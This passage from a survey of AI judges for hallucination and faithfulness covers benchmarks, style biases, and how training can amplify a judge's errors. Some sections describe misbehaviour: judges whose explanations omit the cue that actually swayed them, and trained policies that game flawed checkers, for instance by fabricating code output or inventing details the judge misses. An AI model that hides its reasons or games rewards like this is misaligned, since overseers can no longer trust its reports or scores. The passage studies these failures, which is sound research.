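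Part of VISTA's advantage comes from the worked examples in its prompts, which the plain judge did not have. On FaithDial, DeepSeek-V3 scored 81.7% with the full pipeline, 70.2% without the examples, and 55.5% as a plain judge. Hiding the conversation from step 1 reduced the score to 77.2%, presumably because the model could no longer tell what words like "it" referred to. Removing the store made no difference. Cases like the one about Elvis are rare in FaithDial, where the document for the current turn is usually enough to judge a claim.

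These scores don't use the four classes from step 3. The test sets label nearly everything the document doesn't support as a failure, so Lewis and colleagues failed any turn that contained an opinion or an "I don't know", and told the plain judge to do the same. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how well a judge distinguishes small talk from invented claims.

The original labels are also doubtful. Three linguistics students relabelled 227 turns from the four sets, claim by claim, and disagreed with the original verdict on 60. They failed 52 of these that the original annotators had passed. Of those 52, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted claims, and the other 18 contained subjective or uncertain statements. As with summaries, people who give one verdict on a whole text seem to overlook small faults.

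The students' 888 claims also show what unsupported material in these conversations looks like:

| Label | Claims |
|---|---|
| Verifiable | 418 |
| Out of scope | 227 |
| Lacking evidence | 213 |
| Abstention | 22 |
| Contradicted | 8 |

Contradictions were rare even though Lewis and colleagues had deliberately included conversations that seemed to contain them. The high agreement in *TRILOGUE*, where contradictions dominate, may therefore be weak evidence of how well judges detect the more common fault of adding unsupported claims.

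GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 running VISTA both matched the students' labels on 92.5% of turns, but a judge that marked every turn as failing would have matched them on 83%. The comparison also favours VISTA, because the students labelled claims that DeepSeek-V3 had extracted, using VISTA's own classes. On single claims, where the judge chose among five classes, GPT-5 matched the students' labels 81.5% of the time.

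### When a reply contradicts an earlier one

Because the four sets contain so few contradictions, Lewis and colleagues ran a separate test on 500 dialogues without documents. In half of them, a speaker contradicted something they had said earlier. Because the two halves are the same size, plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

| Model | VISTA as designed | VISTA with the full conversation in steps 2 and 3 | Plain judge |
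|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.6% | 81.8% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.0% | 77.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.6% | 73.6% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2% | 58.2% | 53.4% |

In its original form, VISTA with GPT-5 caught only 15% of the contradictions, but GPT-5 caught 86% once it could read the conversation. Splitting a conversation into separate claims can remove the context that makes two of them incompatible. For example, the claims that the assistant's brother is in the city and that the assistant's brother is out of town could both be true if the assistant had two brothers, and only the conversation shows that there is just one.

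The store helped weaker models here. Removing it lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 77.0% to 66.4%, but GPT-5's by only one point. A strong model can apparently find the relevant earlier statement without the store, and GPT-5 did slightly better with no pipeline at all.

GPT-4o's 78.2% as a plain judge on this test is within the 76% to 83% that Tamber and colleagues measured for it on three sets of ordinary summaries. The comparison is rough, because spotting a contradiction between two turns is a different task from spotting an addition to an article. Still, a conversation does not seem to be much harder to judge than an article when the judge can read all of it. The accuracies on AIS, BEGIN, FaithDial and FADE can't be compared in this way, because those datasets are not balanced and count opinions as faults.

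Lewis and colleagues also tested whether VISTA recognises abstentions, using 500 replies to single requests, half of them refusals. DeepSeek-V3 classified 90.6% of the replies correctly. A judge that can't recognise abstentions will count "I don't know" as an unsupported claim, as FActScore does by default.

### Real conversations with no source

Most everyday chats have no retrieved document. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) introduces AuthenHallu, a benchmark of 400 real conversations from a public collection of chats between people and 25 models from April to August 2023. Each conversation has two question-answer pairs, for a total of 800. The researchers left out groups of conversations that mainly involved writing stories or code, because it is hard to judge objectively whether such answers are wrong.

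Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%) and in 163 of the 400 conversations. The definition of hallucination is much broader than unfaithfulness. Among the 251 answers, 157 conflicted with known facts, 85 conflicted with the user's request (for instance, by not answering it), and nine were inconsistent with the context. Questions about mathematics and about dates had the highest rates, at 60% each. The answers come from 2023 models, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

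Ren and colleagues then asked six open models to find the hallucinated answers. The published precision and recall for four of them imply these counts:

| Judge | Hallucinated answers caught (of 251) | Good answers wrongly flagged (of 549) | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 70 | 43 | 38.5 | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 115 | 87 | 50.8 | 65.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 181 | 155 | 61.7 | 71.9% |
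| Qwen3 32B | 162 | 94 | 63.9 | 73.7% |
| Flagging every answer | 251 | 549 | 47.8 | 50.0% |

Qwen3 had the best F1 score, 63.9, which was about ten points below the agreement between people, who did not agree closely themselves. On the 200 conversations that all three annotators labelled, the average F1 between two of them was 73.8. Larger and newer judges would probably do better, especially on arithmetic and dates, where they make fewer mistakes themselves. Combining several of the open models by majority vote did not beat Qwen3 alone, which suggests that they tend to make the same errors.

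Showing the judge the first exchange before it assessed the second answer lowered the F1 score of five of the six models and raised Qwen3's slightly, to 64.3. Context helped greatly in the contradiction test, but here only nine of the 251 hallucinations were inconsistencies with context. The earlier exchange was therefore of little use for detecting them and may have distracted the weaker models.

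### A judge that opens the cited page

If an answer cites its sources, a judge can check the claims without relying on its own knowledge. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on this idea. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far.

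Outside programming, the judge extracts each claim that has a citation and searches the web for evidence on it, checking after each search whether it has enough and stopping after at most five. It downloads a few of the pages, including PDFs, and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. GPT-5-mini then checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether it fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For programming, the judge checks the whole answer for packages, imports and functions that don't exist.

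Reading the source matters because a model can cite a real paper but describe it falsely. In one case, a model cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and said it covered time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time. SAFE, an earlier search-based checker, reads only the snippets a search engine returns, so it could easily miss such an error.

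Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate of the configurations tested, 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. The rate for GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode was 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. Gemini 3 Pro, which Fan and colleagues tested only without search, had a rate of 61.9%. These models date from late 2025, so the figures don't show how the best current models perform. The figures also average two different measures, the share of claims in three domains and the share of whole answers in programming.

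On research questions, search reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. But 29.5% of its claims still went beyond what the source supported, down from 83.9%. The standard is strict. A claim fails if it is only partly supported or if it cites a legal case with the wrong year. Many of these failures may be exaggerations and slips that a casual reader would forgive.

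Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references in later turns, and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. Some errors therefore carry over, but since only 4% to 20% were repeated, other causes could contribute as much. For example, follow-up questions may ask for more obscure details. In programming, where follow-ups usually narrowed the task to one function or bug, the rates fell.

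To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling some 120 claims from ten answers to research questions.

| Compared with the students' agreed labels | Does the reference exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| One student compared with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

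The first two judges differ by only about four claims on support, but HalluHard's judge costs about a third as much to run. The 87.9% is also plain agreement rather than balanced accuracy. A judge that rejected every claim in answers like those of Opus 4.5 without search would agree with a perfect annotator about 84% of the time.

### Judges for customer service

Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, trained a judge on ByteDance's own chatbot conversations. The judge looks for factual errors, misuse of retrieved results, irrelevant content and logical inconsistencies. It agreed with human labels 82.6% of the time.

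The judge's training data came from checking the verdicts of an early version. When that version flagged a reply, a person reviewed it. Confirmed hallucinations went into the training data with a written reason, and false alarms went in as difficult examples of good replies. When it passed a reply, strong general models checked the verdict instead. If they agreed with the judge, the reply became an easy example of a good one, and if they disagreed, Gao and colleagues discarded it. People therefore never saw the hallucinations the judge missed, and replies with any kind of error that the general models also missed would have entered the training data as good examples.

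The published hallucination rates fit this pattern. On conversations chosen to test for hallucinations, the judge flagged 16.5% of GPT-5.2's replies and 20.1% of Gemini 3 Pro's. If it wrongly flagged good replies at its overall error rate of 17.4%, it would flag even a flawless model more often than it flagged GPT-5.2. Its false-alarm rate is therefore probably lower than 17.4%, so it misses more than 17.4% of real hallucinations, provided it performs about as well on these replies as on the human-labelled ones.

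## What makes a judge prefer the less faithful answer

A preference judge may choose a summary containing an unsupported date because it failed to detect the problem, or because it detected the problem but gave more weight to the summary's smoother sentences and extra detail. Better detection would help only in the first case.

A single verdict can't show which of these happened, so researchers change one thing at a time. If they rewrite an answer's style without changing its claims, any systematic change in the verdict must come from the style. If they add an unsupported claim and keep the style, a judge that still prefers the altered answer either missed the claim or gave other qualities more weight. Researchers can find out which by asking the same judge whether the source supports the claim.

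### Hedged answers lose to plain ones

In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) changed only the style of existing answers by adding epistemic markers, which are phrases that signal how sure a speaker is. They took the 20 markers of confidence (such as "very confidently") and the 20 markers of doubt (such as "I'm not sure") that were most common in model outputs, and had GPT-4o work them into the answers. People then checked that the results read naturally.

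Their first test used 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot gave to factual questions. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the answer under test, and had to say whether the tested answer was correct. Because the judge had the reference answer, a changed verdict is unlikely to result from not knowing the fact. The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong.

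| Judge | Right: plain | Right: confident | Right: hedged | Wrong: plain | Wrong: confident | Wrong: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

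Four of the five judges accepted fewer right answers and fewer wrong answers when the answers were hedged, while GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of both. The effect also depended on which system wrote the answers. GPT-4o's acceptance of right answers fell by 19 points when GPT-4 had written them, but by less than 7 when Bing's chatbot had.

Some of this strictness may be reasonable, since one of the markers, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", sounds like a refusal to answer. But hedging barely changed the accuracy of people doing the same task. They judged 100 answers in each version and were right 87.3% of the time on the plain and confident ones and 87.0% on the hedged ones.

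In the second test, each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. Each judge saw all 823 pairs in both orders. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct response.

| Judge | No markers | Correct one hedged | Incorrect one hedged | Correct one confident | Incorrect one confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 67.4% | 84.1% |
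| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 83.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 70.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% | 89.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% | 90.9% | 95.1% |

Hedging the correct response lowered the judges' accuracy by 5 to 30 points, and adding a marker of confidence lowered it by 2 to 10 points. These judges therefore favour plain statements most, followed by confident phrases and then hedges. Confident hallucinations are usually written as plain statements. Changing summary A's date to the more honest "possibly built in 1887" would probably lower its score.

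Hedging can easily outweigh an ordinary difference in quality. Lee, Hwang and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to judge a stronger GPT model (e.g. GPT-4o) against a weaker one (e.g. GPT-3.5-turbo). The stronger model won 58.6% of the comparisons when neither model used epistemic markers, but only 22.8% when its answers were hedged. That drop of 35.8 points is about four times the 8.6-point lead over an even split that its better quality had given it. On pairs with exactly one correct response, the same judge's score fell by only 16.5 points. In the comparison between models, both answers could be right or both wrong, so there was often less difference in substance to offset the hedging.

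### Padding, an assertive tone and evidence-first judging

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested two other style changes on a set of 1,000 summaries. They padded a summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the tests, the judge compared two paraphrases by the same model, one of which had been altered in one of these ways. People found the unaltered paraphrases hard to tell apart. Out of 100 pairs, one annotator called 94 a tie and another called 92 a tie.

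When the prompt asked only which summary was better overall, padding shifted 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the padded summary. An assertive tone had an effect of the same size. This seems to conflict with the finding that phrases like "very confidently" don't help, but an assertive rewrite changes the whole text. Part of its effect may come from removing qualifiers, which would make the summary read more like a plain statement.

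These shifts are small compared with the effect of a large difference in quality. The same judges chose a language model's summary over one from an older extractive method, which copies sentences out of the document, in at least 97% of comparisons. Padding and tone probably matter most when two summaries are otherwise close. The extractive summaries almost never won, even though they could hardly invent anything, which also shows how little faithfulness counts when a judge is asked for an overall verdict. Copied sentences can still mislead by dropping context, however, and the judges may well have been right, since the language models' summaries were much better written and could have been faithful too.

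Tapwal and colleagues tried two remedies. One told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. This made matters worse, with shifts of 8% to 14% for both style changes. The other, called Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge fix its evidence before it states any preference:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary under the same four criteria, quoting the passages that support each note. It gives no scores and no verdict.
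2. The notes are now final. The judge gives each summary 0 to 5 points per criterion, using only the notes.
3. The judge adds up the points, names a winner and justifies the choice from the notes.

With this procedure, padding and tone changed at most 2% of the verdicts. However, the judges also called 82% to 94% of the unaltered pairs a tie. That was the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that nearly always answers "tie" is hard to influence. The test doesn't show whether the procedure would pick the faithful summary when the other one contains an invention. The paper also gives no confidence intervals.

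The faithful summary can lose even when the judge's notes are perfect, because the four criteria count equally by default. Suppose the judge notes that the article doesn't support summary A's 1887 date, and gives A 3 points for accuracy and summary B 5. If A gets 5 for everything else, and B gets 4 for completeness, 4 for conciseness and 3 for fluency, A still wins by 18 points to 16.

### Stated reasons that leave out the real one

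In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested how far a judge's explanation of its choice can be trusted. They attached invented labels to 100 pairs of answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and to 100 pairs of creative texts. For example, they labelled one answer as written "recently (in 2025)" and the other as written "a long time ago (in 1950)". They then swapped the labels and measured how much more often each of six judges chose the same answer when it had the favoured label.

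On the Reddit questions, the 2025 label shifted choices towards the answer carrying it by 30 percentage points with GPT-4o, 13 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37 with Llama 3 70B. On the creative texts, it shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points. The largest effect came from labelling the authors "educated" and "uneducated", which shifted Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points on the creative texts. Averaged over all the judges and labels, these irrelevant labels shifted choices by about 18 points on the questions and 23 on the creative texts.

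A judge could reasonably trust a 2025 answer over a 1950 one on a scientific question, but its explanation should then mention the date. GPT-4o's explanations never did, and neither did those of three other judges on the Reddit questions. On those questions, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of cases but still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the date evidently didn't stop it from having an effect.

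Swapping the labels "male" and "female" had almost no influence on verdicts. It moved them by no more than 6 points in either direction, with no consistent pattern, and a shift that small could easily be noise with only 100 pairs. Developers may have trained their models to ignore an author's gender but not the date or the author's education.

*The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani) reports the same pattern of unmentioned cues for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This only weakly corroborates the earlier finding, because the two studies share three researchers and both datasets.

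One of Tapwal and colleagues' tests shows why label experiments also need careful controls. They attached the labels "LLM" and "TradML" (for traditional machine learning) to two summaries by the same language model. With a simple prompt, the judges chose the summary marked "LLM" 75%–100% of the time, up from 46%–55% without labels. But they still chose the same summary 75%–100% of the time after the labels were swapped, so a preference for the label "LLM" can't explain the result.

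A judge's explanation is a poor guide to whether it missed an unsupported claim or noticed the claim but gave other qualities more weight. The judge could praise summary A's "useful historical detail" in either case. A controlled change, such as removing the date and having the judge compare the pair again, gives better evidence.

### Pairs that the more faithful answer should win

Changing only the style shows what can sway a judge, but not how often it picks the wrong answer when the answers differ in faithfulness. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built ContextualJudgeBench to test this. It contains 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries based on supplied documents, and the judge has to apply four criteria in a fixed order:

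1. If the documents don't contain the answer, a refusal beats an invented answer. If they do, the answer beats a refusal.
2. If both responses give an answer, the more faithful one wins.
3. If both are equally faithful, the more complete one wins.
4. If both are equally complete, the more concise one wins.

Each pair tests one of these steps. In one faithfulness pair, the question is who has the first pick in the NBA draft, and both responses correctly name the Minnesota Timberwolves. One response should lose because it adds that the Los Angeles Lakers had the first pick in 2018, which the documents don't support.

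Xu and colleagues tested 20 models, 11 of which were specialised judges. The best, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, scored 55.3%, and the specialised SFRJudge-70B scored 51.4%. These scores measure consistent accuracy, which normally credits a judge only when it chooses correctly in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score about 25%, not 50%. They also average all four criteria, so a judge that favours detail will lose points on many of the conciseness pairs without ever preferring an unfaithful answer. The scores show that judges have trouble applying the whole ordering of criteria, but they don't measure how often judges choose unfaithful answers.

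Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used the same benchmark to test 14 open models and several specialised reward models. Most did only slightly better than chance, which is 50% on their measure. They tended to prefer shorter responses, the opposite of what Tapwal and colleagues found. The method of scoring probably explains much of this. For the open models, Franzone and colleagues didn't ask for a verdict but added up the log-probabilities that the model gave to each token of a response:

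$$s(\text{response}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(\text{token}_t)$$

When a developer scores answers by summing the log-probabilities a judge model assigns to their tokens, every extra token makes the sum more negative. A 20-token refusal with an average log-probability of −0.5 scores −10. A 60-token answer with a better average of −0.4 scores −24, so the refusal wins. A judge's length bias can therefore depend on how the developer calculates its preference, as well as on the model.

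Franzone and colleagues also built their own benchmark from 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four models answered from passages that sometimes contained the answer and sometimes didn't, and another model labelled the responses. Before training, the open model Ministral 8B chose the preferred response in 59.3% of the 156 test pairs. The researchers then trained it with DPO on different sets of pairs:

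| Training pairs | Accuracy on the legal test |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal pairs as the models wrote them | 61.9% |
| General pairs from ContextualJudgeBench | 67.6% |
| Legal pairs rewritten to similar lengths | 81.8% |
| General pairs plus the length-matched legal pairs | 84.9% |

Training the judge on the original legal pairs hardly helped. Length was a misleading clue, because refusals are usually much shorter than unsupported answers, while complete answers tend to be longer than incomplete ones. Matching the lengths removed this clue and left the judge to learn from the substance. Some of the gain may have another source, though, because the rewritten refusals followed templates and the judge may have learned to recognise their wording.

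A test on American housing law suggests that Ministral learned more than that. Before training, it answered "yes" to nearly every yes-or-no question, so it was right on 100% of the questions where the answer was "yes" and 0.3% of those where it was "no". After training, it was right on 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions. Two Qwen models gained less than 3 points on the same test, so this kind of training doesn't transfer equally well for every judge.

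### Familiar writing and a judge's own outputs

Judges may also favour text that resembles what they would write. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), nine small judges, most with 1 to 12 billion parameters, chose between human and machine summaries of 562 articles. All the human summaries were about 100 words long, and the researchers asked the summarising models for the same length. A choice counted only if the judge made it in both presentation orders.

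The judges rarely chose the human summary. All but one favoured the machine's summary more strongly when the two summaries shared fewer words and phrases. When the wording was similar, the judges mostly chose by position. Even summaries by a small model, with 1 billion parameters, benefited from the judges' preference.

Fang and colleagues did not measure which summary was better or more faithful, so some of these verdicts may have been correct. Human summaries can't be assumed to be faithful, because the BBC journalists in Maynez and colleagues' study added unsupported material about as often as the models did. Fang and colleagues' results show that small judges favour machine-written summaries, but not that this leads them to choose less faithful ones.

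Measuring a judge's preference for its own outputs raises the same problem, because a model that gives itself high scores may deserve them. To control for this, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers and summaries by nine models. Three people rated each one on qualities that included completeness, correctness and, for summaries, faithfulness. The same nine models then acted as judges. The researchers fitted a regression which, leaving out some constants, has this form:

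$$\text{judge's score} = \beta \times \text{human score} + \gamma \times [\text{own output}] + \lambda \times [\text{same family}]$$

The brackets equal 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.8, $\gamma$ is 0.25 and people rate two answers at 0.5 each. The judge gives another company's answer 0.40 and its own answer 0.65. The difference of 0.25 is its self-preference.

The real effects were far smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own outputs, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same family. The self-preference was around 0.02, on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.00. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could reverse their ranking, but it would rarely lift a bad answer above a good one. Llama 3 8B underrated its own outputs, especially on faithfulness. The human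 ratings were noisy, which may have inflated the estimates if people overlooked real differences in quality.

If a judge gives the same bonus to everything a model writes, the bonus can affect leaderboard rankings but would cancel out in GRPO, where all the answers in a group come from the same policy. Favouritism could still affect training if the judge prefers the answers most typical of its own style. Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, which would have that effect.

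Their data also contain some evidence against a length bias. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association practically disappeared once the regression included human ratings, so the judges apparently liked long answers no more than people did. Length could still mislead the judges, because people may overrate long answers too, and the regression treats human ratings as correct.

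### Stronger judges, reasoning, rubrics and search

Stronger judges seem to be less affected by style. In the pairwise test, hedging the correct response lowered GPT-4o's score by 5 points, compared with 30 for Llama 3 8B. Most judges in the studies of style, labels and self-preference date from 2024 or early 2025, so today's best models may be less affected. But GPT-4o's score dropped 19 points on hedged answers from GPT-4, which shows that a judge's robustness can vary between tasks.

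The evidence on whether reasoning helps judges is mixed. The best model on ContextualJudgeBench was a reasoning model, but Xu and colleagues also found that giving judges more computation when judging could make them worse. Padding and tone had more effect on the small judges that Tapwal and colleagues tested when those judges reasoned through a list of criteria. Reasoning can help a judge find an unsupported claim, but it also gives the judge more chances to credit an answer for fluency or detail.

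A rubric can address the weighting by putting faithfulness first. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue for a similar order. The judge first checks whether a response follows the instructions, then whether it is factually and logically accurate, and then considers style. Under a strict ordering, summary A could not win by 18 points to 16, because fluency would count only if the two summaries were equally accurate.

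Getting the judge to follow the order is difficult. ContextualJudgeBench already assumes one, and the best model still got only just over half of the pairs right. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) found a related problem in 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that decided whether requests to a chatbot were safe. When the definition of "safe" in the prompt changed, the judges mostly kept to the boundaries they had learned in training. They made more use of new facts, and explaining unfamiliar slang and recent events raised their average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%.

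If the same holds for faithfulness, a judge will readily use the article as evidence but may not change how much weight it gives an invented date. That study did not test faithfulness, and a rule against inventing things probably conflicts less with a judge's training than an unusual safety policy does. A developer can avoid the problem by asking for a separate faithfulness verdict and using ordinary software to apply the order of priority. The result then depends on how well the judge detects unsupported claims rather than on how it weighs them against style.

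Search tools mainly help a judge notice errors it would otherwise miss. The HalluHard judge opens the cited page, so it can catch a misdescribed source that a judge relying on memory would accept. But a preference judge that gives one overall verdict can still find the error and decide that the answer's other qualities outweigh it. Search can even make a judge more likely to choose the less faithful answer. A web page that confirmed the 1887 date, for example, would give the judge a new reason to choose summary A.

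## Why training can amplify a judge's small errors

A judge that catches 40% of invented details can still train a policy to invent them, even though it never gives points for a detail being false. The policy learns from the whole score, and inventing details can raise that score on average if a detail usually adds points and the judge only sometimes takes points off for it.

### When an invented detail pays

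A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates this. A policy is summarising the footbridge article and could add an unsupported construction date. The judge favours detail, so the date raises the score by $d$. The date is true with probability $c$. The judge flags false dates at rate $q$ and true ones at rate $f$, and each flag costs $P$ points. Adding the date raises the expected score when

$$d > P\,[(1-c)\,q + c f]$$

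Suppose adding a date raises the judge's score by $d = 0.3$, and the penalty for a date the judge flags as false is $P = 1$. Suppose also that the date is correct with probability $c = 0.4$, and that the judge wrongly flags a fraction $f = 0.1$ of correct dates. If the judge catches 40% of false dates, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28, so adding the date gains 0.02 on average. If it catches 80%, the expected penalty is 0.52, and adding the date loses 0.22 on average. The break-even detection rate is about 43%, so raising detection from 10% to 30% would only slow the spread of invented dates, while raising it from 40% to 50% would reverse it.

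Real judges could easily fall on either side of that threshold. With GPT-5's rates under the old prompt in Google's FACTS test (28% for $q$ and 7% for $f$), the expected penalty is 0.20, so including the date raises the expected reward. With its rates under the new prompt (68% and 27%), the penalty is 0.52, so including the date lowers the expected reward. The comparison is rough because these rates are for whole responses, not single details, but it suggests that changing the prompt could reverse what a policy learns.

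The result also depends on how well the policy can distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones. Even if the judge catches 80% of false dates, adding a date still raises the expected reward when the date is more than about 71% likely to be true. A policy that can make this distinction would learn to add the details that are likely to be true. It would make fewer false claims, but its summaries would remain unfaithful. A strict faithfulness judge would flag true and false dates at the same rate, because the article supports neither. The expected penalty would then be $Pq$ however likely the date was to be true, and adding it would lower the expected reward at any detection rate above 30%.

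### Random errors mostly average out

An average gain of 0.02 is hard to see in a single group of answers, because each dated summary either gains 0.3 or loses 0.7. This noise averages out over many summaries, but the small advantage remains. Over about 2,000 dated summaries, the average would be two standard errors above zero, and a long training run can produce far more summaries than that.

The same averaging protects training from errors that have nothing to do with what an answer says. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a judge that passes or fails each answer and makes random mistakes. Let $J$ be the share of good answers it passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. This is also the average difference in reward between a good and a bad answer. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$, so the difference in advantage is $J/\sigma$.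 If $u$ is the policy's probability of writing a bad answer and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,u^2(1-u)^2$$

During training, bad answers disappear if $J$ is positive and replace good ones if it is negative. As long as $J$ stays positive, a noisier judge slows training but doesn't change where it ends. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point at $J = 0$ when they trained a small model to write Python code and deliberately corrupted its rewards.

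$J$ equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so this theory requires only that a judge do better than chance. GPT-5's balanced accuracy of 70% in the FACTS test is well above the 50% expected by chance.

Experiments also suggest that random errors do little harm. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a small model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4 on six benchmarks with clean rewards. It averaged 47.8 when the checker wrongly failed 10% of right answers and 46.8 when it wrongly passed 10% of wrong ones. However, judges of prose rarely make purely random errors. If a judge misses plausible wrong dates more often than clumsy ones, the formula above doesn't apply, because the policy can learn to write the plausible ones.

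### Systematic errors can grow

Training against an imperfect reward often helps at first and then does harm, a pattern known as reward over-optimisation. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, credit Leo Gao and colleagues (2023) with deriving scaling laws for it, which are formulas for how an effect changes with scale, using reward models that return a continuous score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that early in training, a higher reward tends to mean a better answer, but later the policy usually produces kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

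Egashira and colleagues tested which kinds of error cause this. They trained two small models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a variant of GRPO and an automatic checker with deliberate flaws.

| Flaw in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Randomly passes wrong answers or fails right ones | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Fails right answers written in a common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
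| Passes wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Passes any answer containing the word "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Passes any answer containing the word "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

Wrongly failing one format did little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid it. Passing near misses was worse, because by about step 50 the checker was passing almost every wrong answer, so nearly all the answers in a group had the same reward and training stalled. In the formula, $J$ started positive and fell to about zero as the policy changed. With "Certainly", the models mostly added the word to reasoning that was sound, but with "python", they wrote code that never ran and made up its output.

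The checker's error rate at the start of training predicted these results poorly. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker initially passed very few wrong answers. In one comparison, a checker that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted errors on both sides caused only a plateau, even though it made more mistakes.

Accuracy on a fixed test set can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a judge catches 90% of most kinds of unsupported claim but never catches an invented construction date. If dates make up 2% of the unsupported claims in the test set, the judge catches 88% of them overall. Training against this judge teaches the policy to avoid the claims it catches, but not to stop inventing dates. Once dates make up 80% of the policy's unsupported claims, the same judge catches only 18% of them.

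In earlier work summarised by Egashira and colleagues, model-based judges of maths answers were more accurate than rule-based checkers on a fixed dataset, but they were easier for policies to exploit, and the policies trained with them ended up worse. In another study, more accurate maths judges tended to produce better policies. A test set is therefore still useful for rejecting bad judges, but a good score doesn't guarantee good training.

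### Details that spread without earning anything

An unsupported detail can also become more common when the judge gives no credit for it, provided it tends to appear in answers that score well for other reasons. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait visible in the output, it reduces to

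$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $T$ is the share of outputs with the trait, $s$ is 1 for an output that has it and 0 for one that doesn't, and $\omega$ is the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. Suppose the four footbridge summaries from the GRPO example start out equally likely. Only summary A, which scored highest, has an invented date. If an update multiplies A's probability by 1.14 and the others' by 1, 1 and 0.86, the share with an invented date rises from 25% to 28.5%. The rise is the same if the judge ignored the date and scored A highest only for its phrasing. Further updates keep raising the share in this way only as long as invented dates and good phrasing tend to occur together.

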